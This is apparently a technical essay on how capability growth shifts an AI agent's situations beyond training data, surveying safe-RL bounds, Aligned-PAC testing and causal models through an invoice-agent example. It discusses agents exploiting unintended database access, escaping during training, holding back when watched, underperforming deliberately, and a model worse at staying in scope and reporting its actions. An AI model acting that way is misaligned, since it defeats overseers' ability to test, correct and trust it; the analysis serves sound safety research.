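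Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration keeps such errors small by changing the policy only slightly. On each step, the agent follows the proposed policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. Until it first follows the proposed policy, it encounters situations typical of the old policy, where the estimates are good. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the proposed policy has an average advantage of 0.1 in the old policy's situations. Their rule sets α to 1 in 400 and guarantees an improvement of at least 0.00125.

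Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any small change in an agent's action probabilities. If the largest change in any situation is α and the largest advantage of any action is M, the new policy's reward is at most

4Mγα²/(1 − γ)²

below the estimate. When M is 1 and γ is 0.99, changing the probabilities by 0.1 percent can cost up to 0.04 points, and changing them by 1 percent can cost almost 4. Schulman and colleagues found that following the theory exactly would make the updates very small. Their practical method limits the average change over the situations the old policy visits, rather than the largest change anywhere. This limit defines the "trust region" within which an update must stay.

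Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a guarantee for the average limit and applied it to safety. The engineers assign a cost to unwanted outcomes and choose a ceiling for the total cost. An update can then exceed the ceiling by at most

√(2δ)γM/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted average change, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. M is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation, counted in costs instead of rewards. In simulations, the method trained robots to move while enforcing such constraints. The bound itself is very loose. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and M is 1, it allows an excess of 1,400, even though a cost of 1 on every step would add up to only 100 after discounting.

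These bounds contain a maximum M over all situations, including unvisited ones. Suppose opening the panel has a cost of 1. On every screen the old version visits, the new version's clicks have a cost advantage of 0. The maximum of 1 occurs two clicks along the route, on a screen that appears in none of the old logs. Engineers who estimated M from those logs would get 0 and expect no violations.

A limit on the average change can miss the problem too. The two versions differ in only one of the six choices in an episode, and only in the 5 percent of episodes with a route, which amounts to less than 1 percent of the old version's choices. A limit on the largest change would catch the new version, because the probability of clicking towards the panel jumps from 0 to 1 on the first screen of a route.

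These theorems also do not fully apply to agents that use neural networks. Schulman and colleagues first assume that the agent knows every advantage exactly, then turn to estimates. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative policy iteration yet keeps its guarantee at every update when a neural network or other approximation supplies the values.

### Situations the data never cover

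Conservative policy iteration would reject the new version of the invoice agent because its average advantage on the old screens is negative. The rejection protects the company only by accident, because the data don't include the screen where the other 19 points appear.

Kakade and Langford regard this kind of ignorance as a defect. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a chain of 50 states, and two of its three actions take it further from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then its data don't show which direction is better. They solve this with a restart distribution, which lets the engineers start the agent in situations they choose. If the engineers start the invoice agent on every screen in the network, it will find the panel. The theorem then guarantees an improvement in reward, and opening the panel counts as an improvement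 because it increases reward.

In a simulation, restarts would also let the engineers discover the violation before anyone used the agent. But Kakade and Langford contrast restarts with "irreversible" experience, in which an agent follows a single path and can't go back. Krueger's escape during training would be irreversible in this sense.

How good the final policy is depends on how well the training situations cover those that an optimal policy would visit. Suppose the algorithm stops when no policy has an average advantage of ε or more on the training situations. The policy it returns then falls short of the optimum by at most

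ε/(1 − γ) × the largest ratio of D(π*) to the training distribution,

where π* is now an optimal policy. This ratio is the familiar importance weight. If ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, a ratio of 10 limits the shortfall to 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a ratio of 100 allows a shortfall of 1, which rules nothing out. If the optimal policy visits a situation that the training data lack altogether, there is no finite limit.

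Offline learning, in which an agent learns from fixed logs without taking any actions itself, depends entirely on such ratios. A coverage condition requires the ratios to stay below some finite number. Importance weighting failed on the Portuguese mail because the data violated this condition.

The logs may not have to cover everything, though. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which studies how to train language models from human preferences, gives a guarantee that requires the logs to cover only the policy that the learned policy is compared with. The guarantee relies on pessimism, which means giving a low value to actions whose results are uncertain. A pessimistic invoice agent could learn careful filing from logs of careful filing, and it wouldn't need data about the panel to avoid it. But it would have no guarantee of matching a policy that goes beyond the logs, and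 developers often want a more capable agent so that it can do new things.

### When the reward is learned as well

In many systems, the reward also comes from a model, which learns from people's ratings. Suppose accountants rate complete invoice episodes. They would give an episode with the panel −20 points, but the reward model predicts +20. If 1 in 10,000 rated episodes includes the panel and the model is right about all the others, it looks very accurate, with an average error of 40/10,000, or 0.004 points.

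Training the agent to maximise this reward sends it to the panel in 5 percent of episodes. The reward model's average error is now 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, 500 times as large as before. By the accountants' ratings, an agent that only filed invoices would earn 2 points per episode, while this one earns 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. So low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the difference between the best available reward and the reward the agent gets. The reward model has not changed, but optimisation has moved the agent towards the episodes the model gets wrong.

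A lemma in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* limits how much accuracy a reward model can lose in this way. It uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average squared importance weight minus 1. By a standard inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most

√((1 + χ²) × mean squared error on the training data).

In the invoice example, 1 + χ² is about 25.9 and the mean squared error is 0.16, so the limit is 2.04 points, just above the true error of 2. If the rated episodes had never included the panel, χ² would be infinite and there would be no limit.

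Engineers can use this result by penalising policies that move too far from the data, but the kind of movement they penalise matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalties on changes in an agent's action probabilities with penalties on changes in the states it visits. In simulations of glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, the action penalty failed to improve the true reward beyond that of the original policy. This may be because small changes in actions can lead to entirely new states, as happened when the invoice agent changed fewer than 1 percent of its choices. Penalising changes in visited states is harder to implement because it requires estimating how often the agent visits each state.

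### Mistakes that nobody can undo

DAgger's guarantee was weakest where the expert couldn't repair the learner's mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this case. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. A 99.99 percent chance per step falls to 37 percent over 10,000 steps. The agent never observes these chances. Its goal is to become almost as safe as the mentor overall, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

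Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

To see why, suppose that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing the answer for one section gives no clue about the others. A million inputs arrive, and the agent asks about 1,000 of them. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

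#### What the positive results assume

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can succeed under additional assumptions. The mentor's policy must stay fixed and belong to a family of policies that the agent knows. The family must also be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For some families, the result also depends on the inputs not being too concentrated in a few places.

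Another assumption is local generalisation, which means that advice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Using the mentor's action for x′ on input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure how far a new input is from those it has asked about.

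Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero as the number of steps grows. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to choose which action to propose. It updates the weights with the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. After proposing an action, it finds the nearest earlier question to which the mentor answered with that action and asks for help if that question is too far away, so any remaining mistake is small.

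Comparing actions helps with the vulnerable search box, which a detector of unfamiliar screens would miss. The mentor has never answered with the database command, so the algorithm would find no matching earlier question and would ask for help. This works only if the engineers treat each command as a separate action. If they define the action as "type something in the search box", the algorithm will find many matches and let the agent proceed.

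#### Actions that change later situations

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that seek reward, are never reset, and can permanently change their situation through their actions. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent cannot tell which is which until it has chosen.

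Some earlier theories measure only how well an agent acts in the situations it reaches. By that standard, an agent that has chosen the bad action performs perfectly from then on, because none of its later actions makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's reward in its own situations with the reward the mentor would have earned in the situations the mentor would have reached. The agent's regret therefore includes the harm from reaching a worse situation. They proved that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

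They also acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an effectively perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. The agent must also be able to observe everything important about its situation.

The number of questions is another obstacle. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls to one question per ten steps after 10,000 steps when n is 1, and after 10²² steps when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

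The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever do better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can eventually reach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result also assumes a finite number of situations, so the agent could ask about all of them given enough time.

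### How the older theory does on the three tests

Reinforcement learning can describe a shift that depends on the learner in more detail than a general response map can. The distribution of visited states depends on the starting states, the policy and the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A change in policy can therefore shift this distribution even if the transition rule stays the same, as in Ngo's example of a model that becomes dangerous without leaving its training environment.

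The theory can represent growing capability to some extent. It fixes the list of possible actions from the start, and a more capable learner finds a policy that earns more reward from the same list. The database command was always on the invoice agent's list. In a small network with a complete map of the links between screens, engineers could calculate the policy with the highest reward and discover the panel before any agent could plan six steps ahead. This calculation passes all three tests, but it requires the engineers to know the transition rule and to plan better than the agent.

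When the transition rule is unknown, the theory still bounds the harm, but the most important terms in those bounds depend on situations outside the data. The bound for DAgger depends on u, the loss incurred in recovering from a mistake. The bounds for trust regions include the largest advantage in any situation, and those for offline learning include a coverage ratio. Engineers can estimate these terms by running the agent in a simulation or by assuming something about unvisited situations. The theory therefore fails the third test on dangerous inputs, where developers can't safely run the agent.

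Sceptics are right that several parts of the safety claim are not new. Ross and Bagnell knew that a learner creates its own test data, and Kakade and Langford knew that data from the old policy can give a misleading picture of a better one. Plaut and colleagues have proved that there are ways to deal with irreversible mistakes other than learning by trial and error.

Deception fits the older theory less well, even if the state includes whether anyone is watching. In DAgger, the expert can correct the learner only in situations the expert sees, and the agent studied by Plaut and colleagues asks for help because its algorithm requires it to. Neither method's guarantee covers an agent that chooses when to reveal what it would do.

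The theory also assumes that someone can supply the right answer. DAgger assumes an expert who can label any situation the learner reaches, and Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor whose actions are safe enough to copy. Dewey's evaluation breakdown begins when an agent's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its overseers to judge. An accountant who knows nothing about databases can show the invoice agent which invoice to file next, but can't tell whether a database command the agent proposes is harmless.

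## Counting the system's influence as part of the loss

The guarantees in reinforcement learning depend on situations that a new policy visits and the old one doesn't. Engineers can avoid this by changing what they count as data, as they did when they described each invoice episode only by its starting stack and network. The distribution is then exogenous, and the loss includes everything the agent causes.

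That description left out chance. Suppose the network drops one click in ten at random. Two episodes with the same start can then end differently. To deal with this, the engineers can draw the random numbers before the episode begins, one between 0 and 1 for each of the six clicks. A click fails if its number is below 0.1. A data point x now consists of the stack, the network and the six numbers, none of which the agent can affect. Given x, the outcome depends only on the policy, so

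R(π) = E[ℓ(π, x)], with x drawn from D.

Here the model appears only in the loss, whereas in the performative risk it also appeared in the distribution D(h). The old version of the agent still has a risk of 0. The new version reaches the panel only if a route exists and all six clicks work, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.027.

Chance can be separated from choice in this way for any transition rule. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) write the rule as a function g(s, a, p), which gives the next situation from the current situation s, the action a and a random number p. Every policy earns the same average reward in the rewritten problem as in the original.

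### One set of tests for a whole family of policies

We can test every spam filter on the same labelled emails. By a standard inequality, about 2,120 emails are enough to estimate the error rates of 1,000 filters with 95 percent confidence that every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true rate. A million filters need only about 3,500 emails, because the number of emails required grows with the logarithm of the number of filters.

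Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) pointed out in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that the logs of one policy are of little use for evaluating another. If engineers run new episodes for each policy, the amount of data they need grows in proportion to the number of policies, rather than to its logarithm as it would if they could test every policy on the same data.

Their solution was the trajectory tree. A simulator computes what happens after each possible first action, then each possible second action, and so on to the end of the episode. Any policy follows a single path through the tree, so one tree is enough to evaluate every policy. With two actions at each step, the tree contains 127 situations for a six-step episode and about 2 million for a 20-step episode.

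The method also works for infinite families of policies, provided they are simple enough. Simplicity is usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the family contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. On 100 situations, a family with a VC dimension of 3 can produce fewer than 750,000 of the about 10³⁰ possible patterns of action. Kearns and colleagues used this limit on the number of patterns to prove that the number of trees needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and does not depend on how large or complicated the environment is.

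PEGASUS reduced the computation the method needs by fixing the random numbers. Ng and Jordan call a starting state with its random numbers a scenario. A scenario determines a whole tree, but the engineers only have to compute the path that a given policy takes. For a 20-step episode, they simulate 20 steps per policy instead of computing 2 million situations. In one experiment, Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides, none longer than about 1.07 km. Earlier researchers had reported policies that took winding routes of about 7 km to the same goal.

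For the invoice company, such a guarantee can cover versions it has not yet released. Suppose the engineers have a planning program whose depth they can set from 1 to 20 steps. About 33,000 scenarios are enough to estimate the violation rates of all 20 versions to within 1 percentage point. The engineers would see the rate jump at a depth of six while the company was still using the three-step version. They would still have to run each version in the simulator, but the guarantee makes the scores reliable even if training picked a policy because it scored well on those same scenarios.

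#### When the family is too rich

The guarantee weakens as the family grows, and families of large neural networks are enormous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the available complexity measures often give bounds too loose to explain how well modern networks generalise.

When there are many actions to choose from, testing can overrate even a simple policy. Ng and Jordan give an example in which every action earns 1 point half the time and loses 1 point otherwise, so every policy averages 0. A random number decides the outcome, and each action loses on a different half of the possible numbers. With infinitely many actions, at least one action earns 1 point on every number the engineers drew for testing. A policy that always takes that action averages 1 in testing but 0 in use.

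Agents that type text have almost infinitely many actions. Real software is much less arbitrary than this example, but the engineers need an assumption about how commands affect it as well as a limit on the family of policies. Ng and Jordan assume that small changes in the situation or the random numbers cause limited changes in what happens next. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) also derives guarantees that depend on how smoothly the environment, the reward and the policy behave. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same approach to agents that meet visual distractions in testing. The invoice agent's sudden turn towards the panel fits these smoothness assumptions poorly.

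### Many requirements instead of one loss

Engineers can avoid the problem of rich families by choosing one model and then testing it on fresh data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build their framework, Aligned-PAC, around such tests. They also replace the single loss with many requirements, because listing specific things a system should do is easier than writing one formula for good behaviour.

Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ) of a loss, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. On ordinary networks, the invoice company might require the agent to leave unfiled at most 10 percent of the invoices it could have filed. A second requirement might cover only networks with an open support account and use a loss of 1 for opening the panel and a threshold of 0.

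The thresholds prevent good results on one requirement from making up for failure on another. Suppose an update reduces the share of unfiled invoices from 8 to 2 percent but raises the violation rate from 0 to 5 percent. The average of the two losses falls from 0.04 to 0.035, which looks like progress, but the agent already met the first threshold before the update and now fails the second.

Requirements come from a population 𝒯, and developers train on a sample of them. For a requirement t, let r(h) be the model's true average loss. The model's risk over a collection Q of requirements is

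R(h; Q) = E[max(r(h) − τ, 0)²], with t drawn from Q.

The mis-alignment gap is the risk over the whole population minus the risk over the training requirements. A large gap means that the model performs much worse over the whole population than it did in training. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small.

#### How many tests the theorem requires

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a way to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers draw

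N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples of each,

both rounded up. They also draw N times from the training requirements, with fresh examples, and subtract one estimated risk from the other. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 percent, N is 3,506 and k is 10. Both halves of the estimate together use 70,120 examples.

An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse because the risk squares each violation. A model that meets every training requirement but exceeds every threshold in the population by 0.3 has a gap of 0.09, so an estimate of zero with an accuracy of 0.1 would not rule out such a model. An accuracy of 0.01 would require about 70 million examples.

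The first method needs many examples partly because of a bias that adding requirements can't remove. Suppose a model's true loss on a requirement is 0.5 and the threshold is also 0.5. The model passes, but its average loss on a sample of 10 examples will often be slightly above the threshold. The average squared excess is 0.0125 when it should be 0, and only more examples per requirement will reduce it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore give a second method, which combines many quick assessments with a few thorough ones. The number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. With the constants in their proof, however, the second method takes about 4 million examples at an accuracy of ε = 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the first only when ε is below about 0.0015.

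A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. With 35 examples for each of 60 requirements (2,100 in all), a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10 percent of requirements has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 60.

A violation rate of 5 percent is within that margin, so this test is too lenient for the administrator panel. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the number of examples per requirement from 35 to about 347,000. Requirements with a threshold of zero would need only about 700 examples each for the same assurance, because a single violation fails the model.

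#### What Aligned-PAC leaves open

All these guarantees depend on the chosen population of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a large collection may contain many near-duplicates and still omit something important. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but it might share blind spots with the model under test. If it adapted its proposals to that model, the theorems would no longer apply.

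They also leave open how many training requirements a model must satisfy before it is likely to satisfy unseen ones. Their training method repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements that a model fails. Under strong assumptions, this method produces a random mixture of models that meets every training requirement, but the guarantee applies only to the mixture's average. If one model in 100 always opened the panel and the others never did, the mixture's violation rate would be 1 percent.

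### A new test for every version

Each of these guarantees covers only the model under test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had themselves considered this restriction a serious obstacle nine years earlier. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they and Shammah criticised companies that hoped to demonstrate safety by counting miles driven. If a single line of planning code changed, they wrote, "the testing must start all over again". Dewey made the same point about yesterday's version of a model.

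A defender of the reformulation can accept this and test every version, since simulated episodes take few resources to run. AI companies already work this way. OpenAI requires new models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. It also tested Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and found it significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

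The next version showed why a good record doesn't carry over. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting what it had done. The developers would have missed this if they had relied on the earlier version's results.

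Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe system will pass by luck. Suppose a company builds 14 unsafe versions in a row and tests each one, stopping when one passes. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one will. The company can bring this back down to 5 percent by testing each version on 113 new requirements instead of 60, which is feasible. The theorem depends on the requirements being new, so it no longer applies if developers retrain a model on the tests it failed and then repeat those tests.

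### The simulator must contain the option

The reformulation moves the problem of missing support, which made importance weighting fail, from the distribution D to the transition rule g. The starting conditions have the same distribution for every policy, but the engineers need g to be correct in every state a policy might reach. If the simulated search box only looks up invoice numbers, the database command does nothing in the simulator, and the new version passes every test.

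Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a similar point about driving simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts a car's accident rate almost perfectly under one driving policy. Then a new policy replaces it and, with a probability of one in 100 million, makes a strange move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old policy never made this move, so the simulator could have been accurate without modelling how people react to the move. The researchers concluded that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

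The defender would respond by improving the simulator. The invoice company can do this quite well by copying its real network, including the outdated software. The copied search box will then run the command even if no one has thought of it, so tests can sometimes include options the engineers don't know about. The driving simulator is harder to fix because it lacked human reactions, and people can't be copied exactly as software can. A copy also doesn't help against an agent that holds back whenever it recognises a test.

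Episodes can also affect one another. If the agent leaves the support account logged in, the next episode starts from a network that the agent has altered, so D depends on the policy after all. The engineers can make D exogenous again by treating the whole period of use as one long episode. A year of use then becomes a single data point, so 59 tests require 59 simulated years.

### Catastrophes as data points

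Failures have to happen before a statistical test can detect them. For self-driving cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousand times safer than human drivers. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even driving that far would not settle whether a car meets the target, since a car that exactly met it would have about a 37 percent chance of completing the distance without a fatality. A company also can't run the test on public roads if its cars might be much worse than the target.

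Aligned-PAC offers a partial answer by giving hazards their own requirements, however rare they are in ordinary use. Suppose only one network in 100,000 has a route to the panel. The engineers would need about 300,000 ordinary episodes for a 95 percent chance of meeting such a network. If they instead build a requirement from these networks alone, the new version opens the panel in the first episode. They can then multiply the violation rate on these networks by 1/100,000 to get the rate in ordinary use.

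This works when somebody can identify the hazard and reproduce it safely. For Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, reproducing the hazard may mean giving the system a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and an accurate average loss would then include that catastrophe. Giving a requirement more weight makes its examples more frequent but doesn't make them safer to collect. This leaves open whether developers can approach such inputs in smaller steps.

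In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote rules that define careful driving, so that engineers could prove that a car's planning software never causes an accident. Only sensing errors then need statistical testing, which they estimated would take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. The testing can use recordings because a car's actions have little effect on how well its sensors work, and independent sensors can check one another.

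A proof of this kind covers every planner that obeys the rules, so a more capable planner doesn't need a new proof. The invoice company could do the same by blocking every command that changes the database except the one for filing an invoice, and proving that the block works. It would not need to predict which command a later version might discover. But the proof would cover only the database. An agent could still get the stack approved without typing a command if it could persuade an accountant to approve it.

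## Describing shifts as interventions in a causal model

The engineers left the accountant out of their description of the system, so a proof about the database would not cover the accountant. A causal model makes this kind of choice explicit. It consists of a list of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of its direct causes. In a causal model, a distribution shift is an intervention, a change from outside the model that alters one or more variables and whose effects follow the arrows.

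### Causal influence diagrams

Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give the example of an AI agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. The agent knows the month and decides whether to switch the sprinkler on. It gains reward when the grass is wet and loses some for using water.

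A causal influence diagram of this task contains a decision D, a utility U (the number the agent tries to maximise) and chance variables for everything else, here the month M, rain R and wet grass W. The probability of any combination of values is

P(M) × P(R | M) × π(D | M) × P(W | R, D),

where π is the agent's policy. The diagram leaves π open for the agent to choose.

An intervention replaces one of these factors and leaves the others unchanged. For instance, moving the sprinkler to a desert replaces P(R | M) with a much lower chance of rain, but rain wets the grass as before. The notation do(R = 0) stands for an intervention that prevents rain. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Dry grass beside an idle sprinkler is evidence that it hasn't rained, but drying the grass with a fan does not stop the rain.

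### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define an agent by how it adapts, as a function Γ that takes a shift σ and returns a policy, Γ(σ). The agent knows which shift has taken place but cannot retrain. Its regret is the highest average utility possible after the shift minus the average utility it achieves.

Richens and Everitt considered shifts that change a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant, and random mixtures of such shifts. They proved that, for almost every task of the kind they studied, an agent with zero regret under all these shifts must have learned the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the learned model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, they proved that an approximate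 causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The proof shows how an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a light is on, and the observer wants to know whether a switch affects the light. With the switch down, the light is off 70 percent of the time, so the agent guesses "off". If the observer forces the light on, the agent guesses "on". The observer announces a lottery in which the switch will be down with probability q, and otherwise the light will be forced on. Guessing "off" is right with probability 0.7q and guessing "on" with probability 1 − 0.7q, so the agent changes its guess when q is 5/7. From that value the observer can calculate the 70 percent figure. If a similar lottery with the switch up gives 10 percent, the switch must affect the light.

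Pneumonia causes shadows on X-rays, so an outbreak makes both more common, while a fault in the X-ray machine affects only the shadows. Both changes are ordinary dataset shifts, and the theorem implies that a classifier that adapts well to both must have learned which variable causes the other. Richens and Everitt point out that this generally can't be learned from records of the two variables together without further assumptions.

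An online commentary, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, notes that the agent in the theorem is told about the shift from outside the diagram, whereas a real agent would have to detect it with its own senses. The reconstruction also describes the agent's behaviour using variables the observer chose, and it does not show that the agent uses such a model internally.

#### Shifts that the theorem leaves out

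Richens and Everitt study changes in the environment. They exclude changes to the utility and "do not consider shifts that change the agent's decision", except for masking, which removes some of the policy's inputs. Hiding the company names from the invoice agent would be masking, and if nothing else let the agent tell test networks from real ones, it would have to treat both alike. The theorem also does not cover changes to the list of variables.

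The theorem also requires that the decision not affect any chance variable that matters to the utility. This holds for a classifier but not for a sprinkler or an invoice agent. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a workshop paper, removes this restriction, but its algorithm requires the observer to know in advance every variable and the direct effects of the decision. For the invoice agent's search box, the observer would have to know what each command does.

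These exclusions matter because a capability-caused shift begins with the agent. When the company replaces the old invoice agent with the new one, it swaps one function Γ for another without intervening on any chance variable. An increase in capability is therefore not itself a shift in the environment, and the framework needs another way to represent it.

### When training leaves the goal open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an agent robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal for a given goal under every shift in the set. Developers can train on only some shifts, and two goals may have the same optimal policies under all of those. They call this goal-environment ambiguity. In CoinRun, for example, "reach the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" are ambiguous if the coin is always at the right-hand end during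 training.

Goal misgeneralisation then has an exact definition. It occurs when an agent is robustly capable for the training goal on the training shifts, but on some new shifts is robustly capable for a different goal and has policies that are very poor by the standard of the training goal.

Friedl and colleagues proved that training can produce an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal whenever that goal and the training goal have the same optimal policies on the training shifts but diverge elsewhere. The proof assumes that training might produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training shifts. An agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the training goal on those shifts, so training could have produced it.

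The result depends heavily on its proviso. Real training methods favour some agents over others, and OpenAI's finding that training for good conduct improved behaviour on unrelated tests suggests that these methods can favour the better agents. The result makes premise 4 of the safety argument precise by showing that a perfect training record does not determine the agent's goal, but it does not give a probability that the goal is wrong.

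Friedl and colleagues mainly ask whether training can make an AI report its beliefs honestly. In one of their examples, engineers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The agent might learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether an engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for an engineer to notice. The problem is worse if the engineers make predictable mistakes during training. Under the paper's assumptions, every robustly capable agent then learns to reproduce the engineers' verdicts. The original invoice reward has a similar flaw, because it counts a stack approved through the panel as 20 filed invoices.

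### Capability as a set of shifts

Friedl and colleagues' definitions suggest a way to describe growing capability. For an agent Γ and a goal G, let

K(Γ, G) = {σ : Γ(σ) is optimal for G}.

An agent becomes more capable at G when this set grows. In the invoice agent example, episodes last six steps, and each intervention fixes the length of the route to the panel in every network. One goal is to empty the stack by any means, and the other is to file invoices without opening the panel.

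| Route to the panel | Old version | New version | Optimal for emptying the stack | Optimal for filing without the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 clicks | Opens panel | Opens panel | Both | Neither |
| 4 to 6 clicks | Files | Opens panel | New only | Old only |
| No route, or over 6 clicks | Files | Files | Both | Both |

The set for emptying the stack is larger for the new version than for the old one, and it now includes the company's original network, where 5 percent of episodes have a six-click route. The set for proper filing is smaller. In this framework, "more capable" therefore has a meaning only relative to a specified goal.

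Now suppose the engineers correct the reward, so that opening the panel loses 20 points, but train only in networks without a route. The penalty never applies, and training is consistent with either goal. If both versions learn to empty the stack, they have identical, perfect records. The growth in capability has added routes of four to six clicks, and training has not determined which goal the agent pursues when one of those routes is present.

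Unlike the response map of performative prediction, this description gives capability a place of its own. A causal diagram can also distinguish the four ways in which violations appeared earlier:

- The IT department's new menus are an intervention on route length.
- An agent that leaves the support account logged in requires an arrow from one episode's decision to the next episode's account.
- The database command requires a variable for the search box's software and a change in Γ.
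- An agent that holds back while watched requires a variable for whether engineers read the logs, which the agent infers from the company names.

#### Capability as the length of a plan

A set of shifts is an indirect way to describe an agent that has simply learned to plan further ahead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead measures capability within a fixed environment, where the agent must achieve a series of sub-goals in order. It uses two numbers, the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, n, and a failure rate, δ, which limits how far the agent's chance of success falls below the best possible. This measure fits the invoice agent only loosely, because "reach the panel eventually" counts as one sub-goal however many clicks it takes.

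Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can extract a model of its environment. If an action leads to a certain next state with probability P, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P at 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.33 for an agent that handles 6 sub-goals and 0.11 for one that handles 51. Engineers can therefore get a better model of the environment from a more capable agent, and that model may include routes they had overlooked. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

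Rare transitions are harder to recover. For a transition with a 5 percent probability, the formula guarantees an error below 0.01 only if the agent can handle more than 1,000 sub-goals. The theorem also assumes fixed lists of states and actions and an agent that observes its full state. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, provided the environment resets between episodes. Both results require the agent to pursue whatever goal the engineers give it, so an agent that deliberately underperforms could mislead them.

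### Options missing from the diagram

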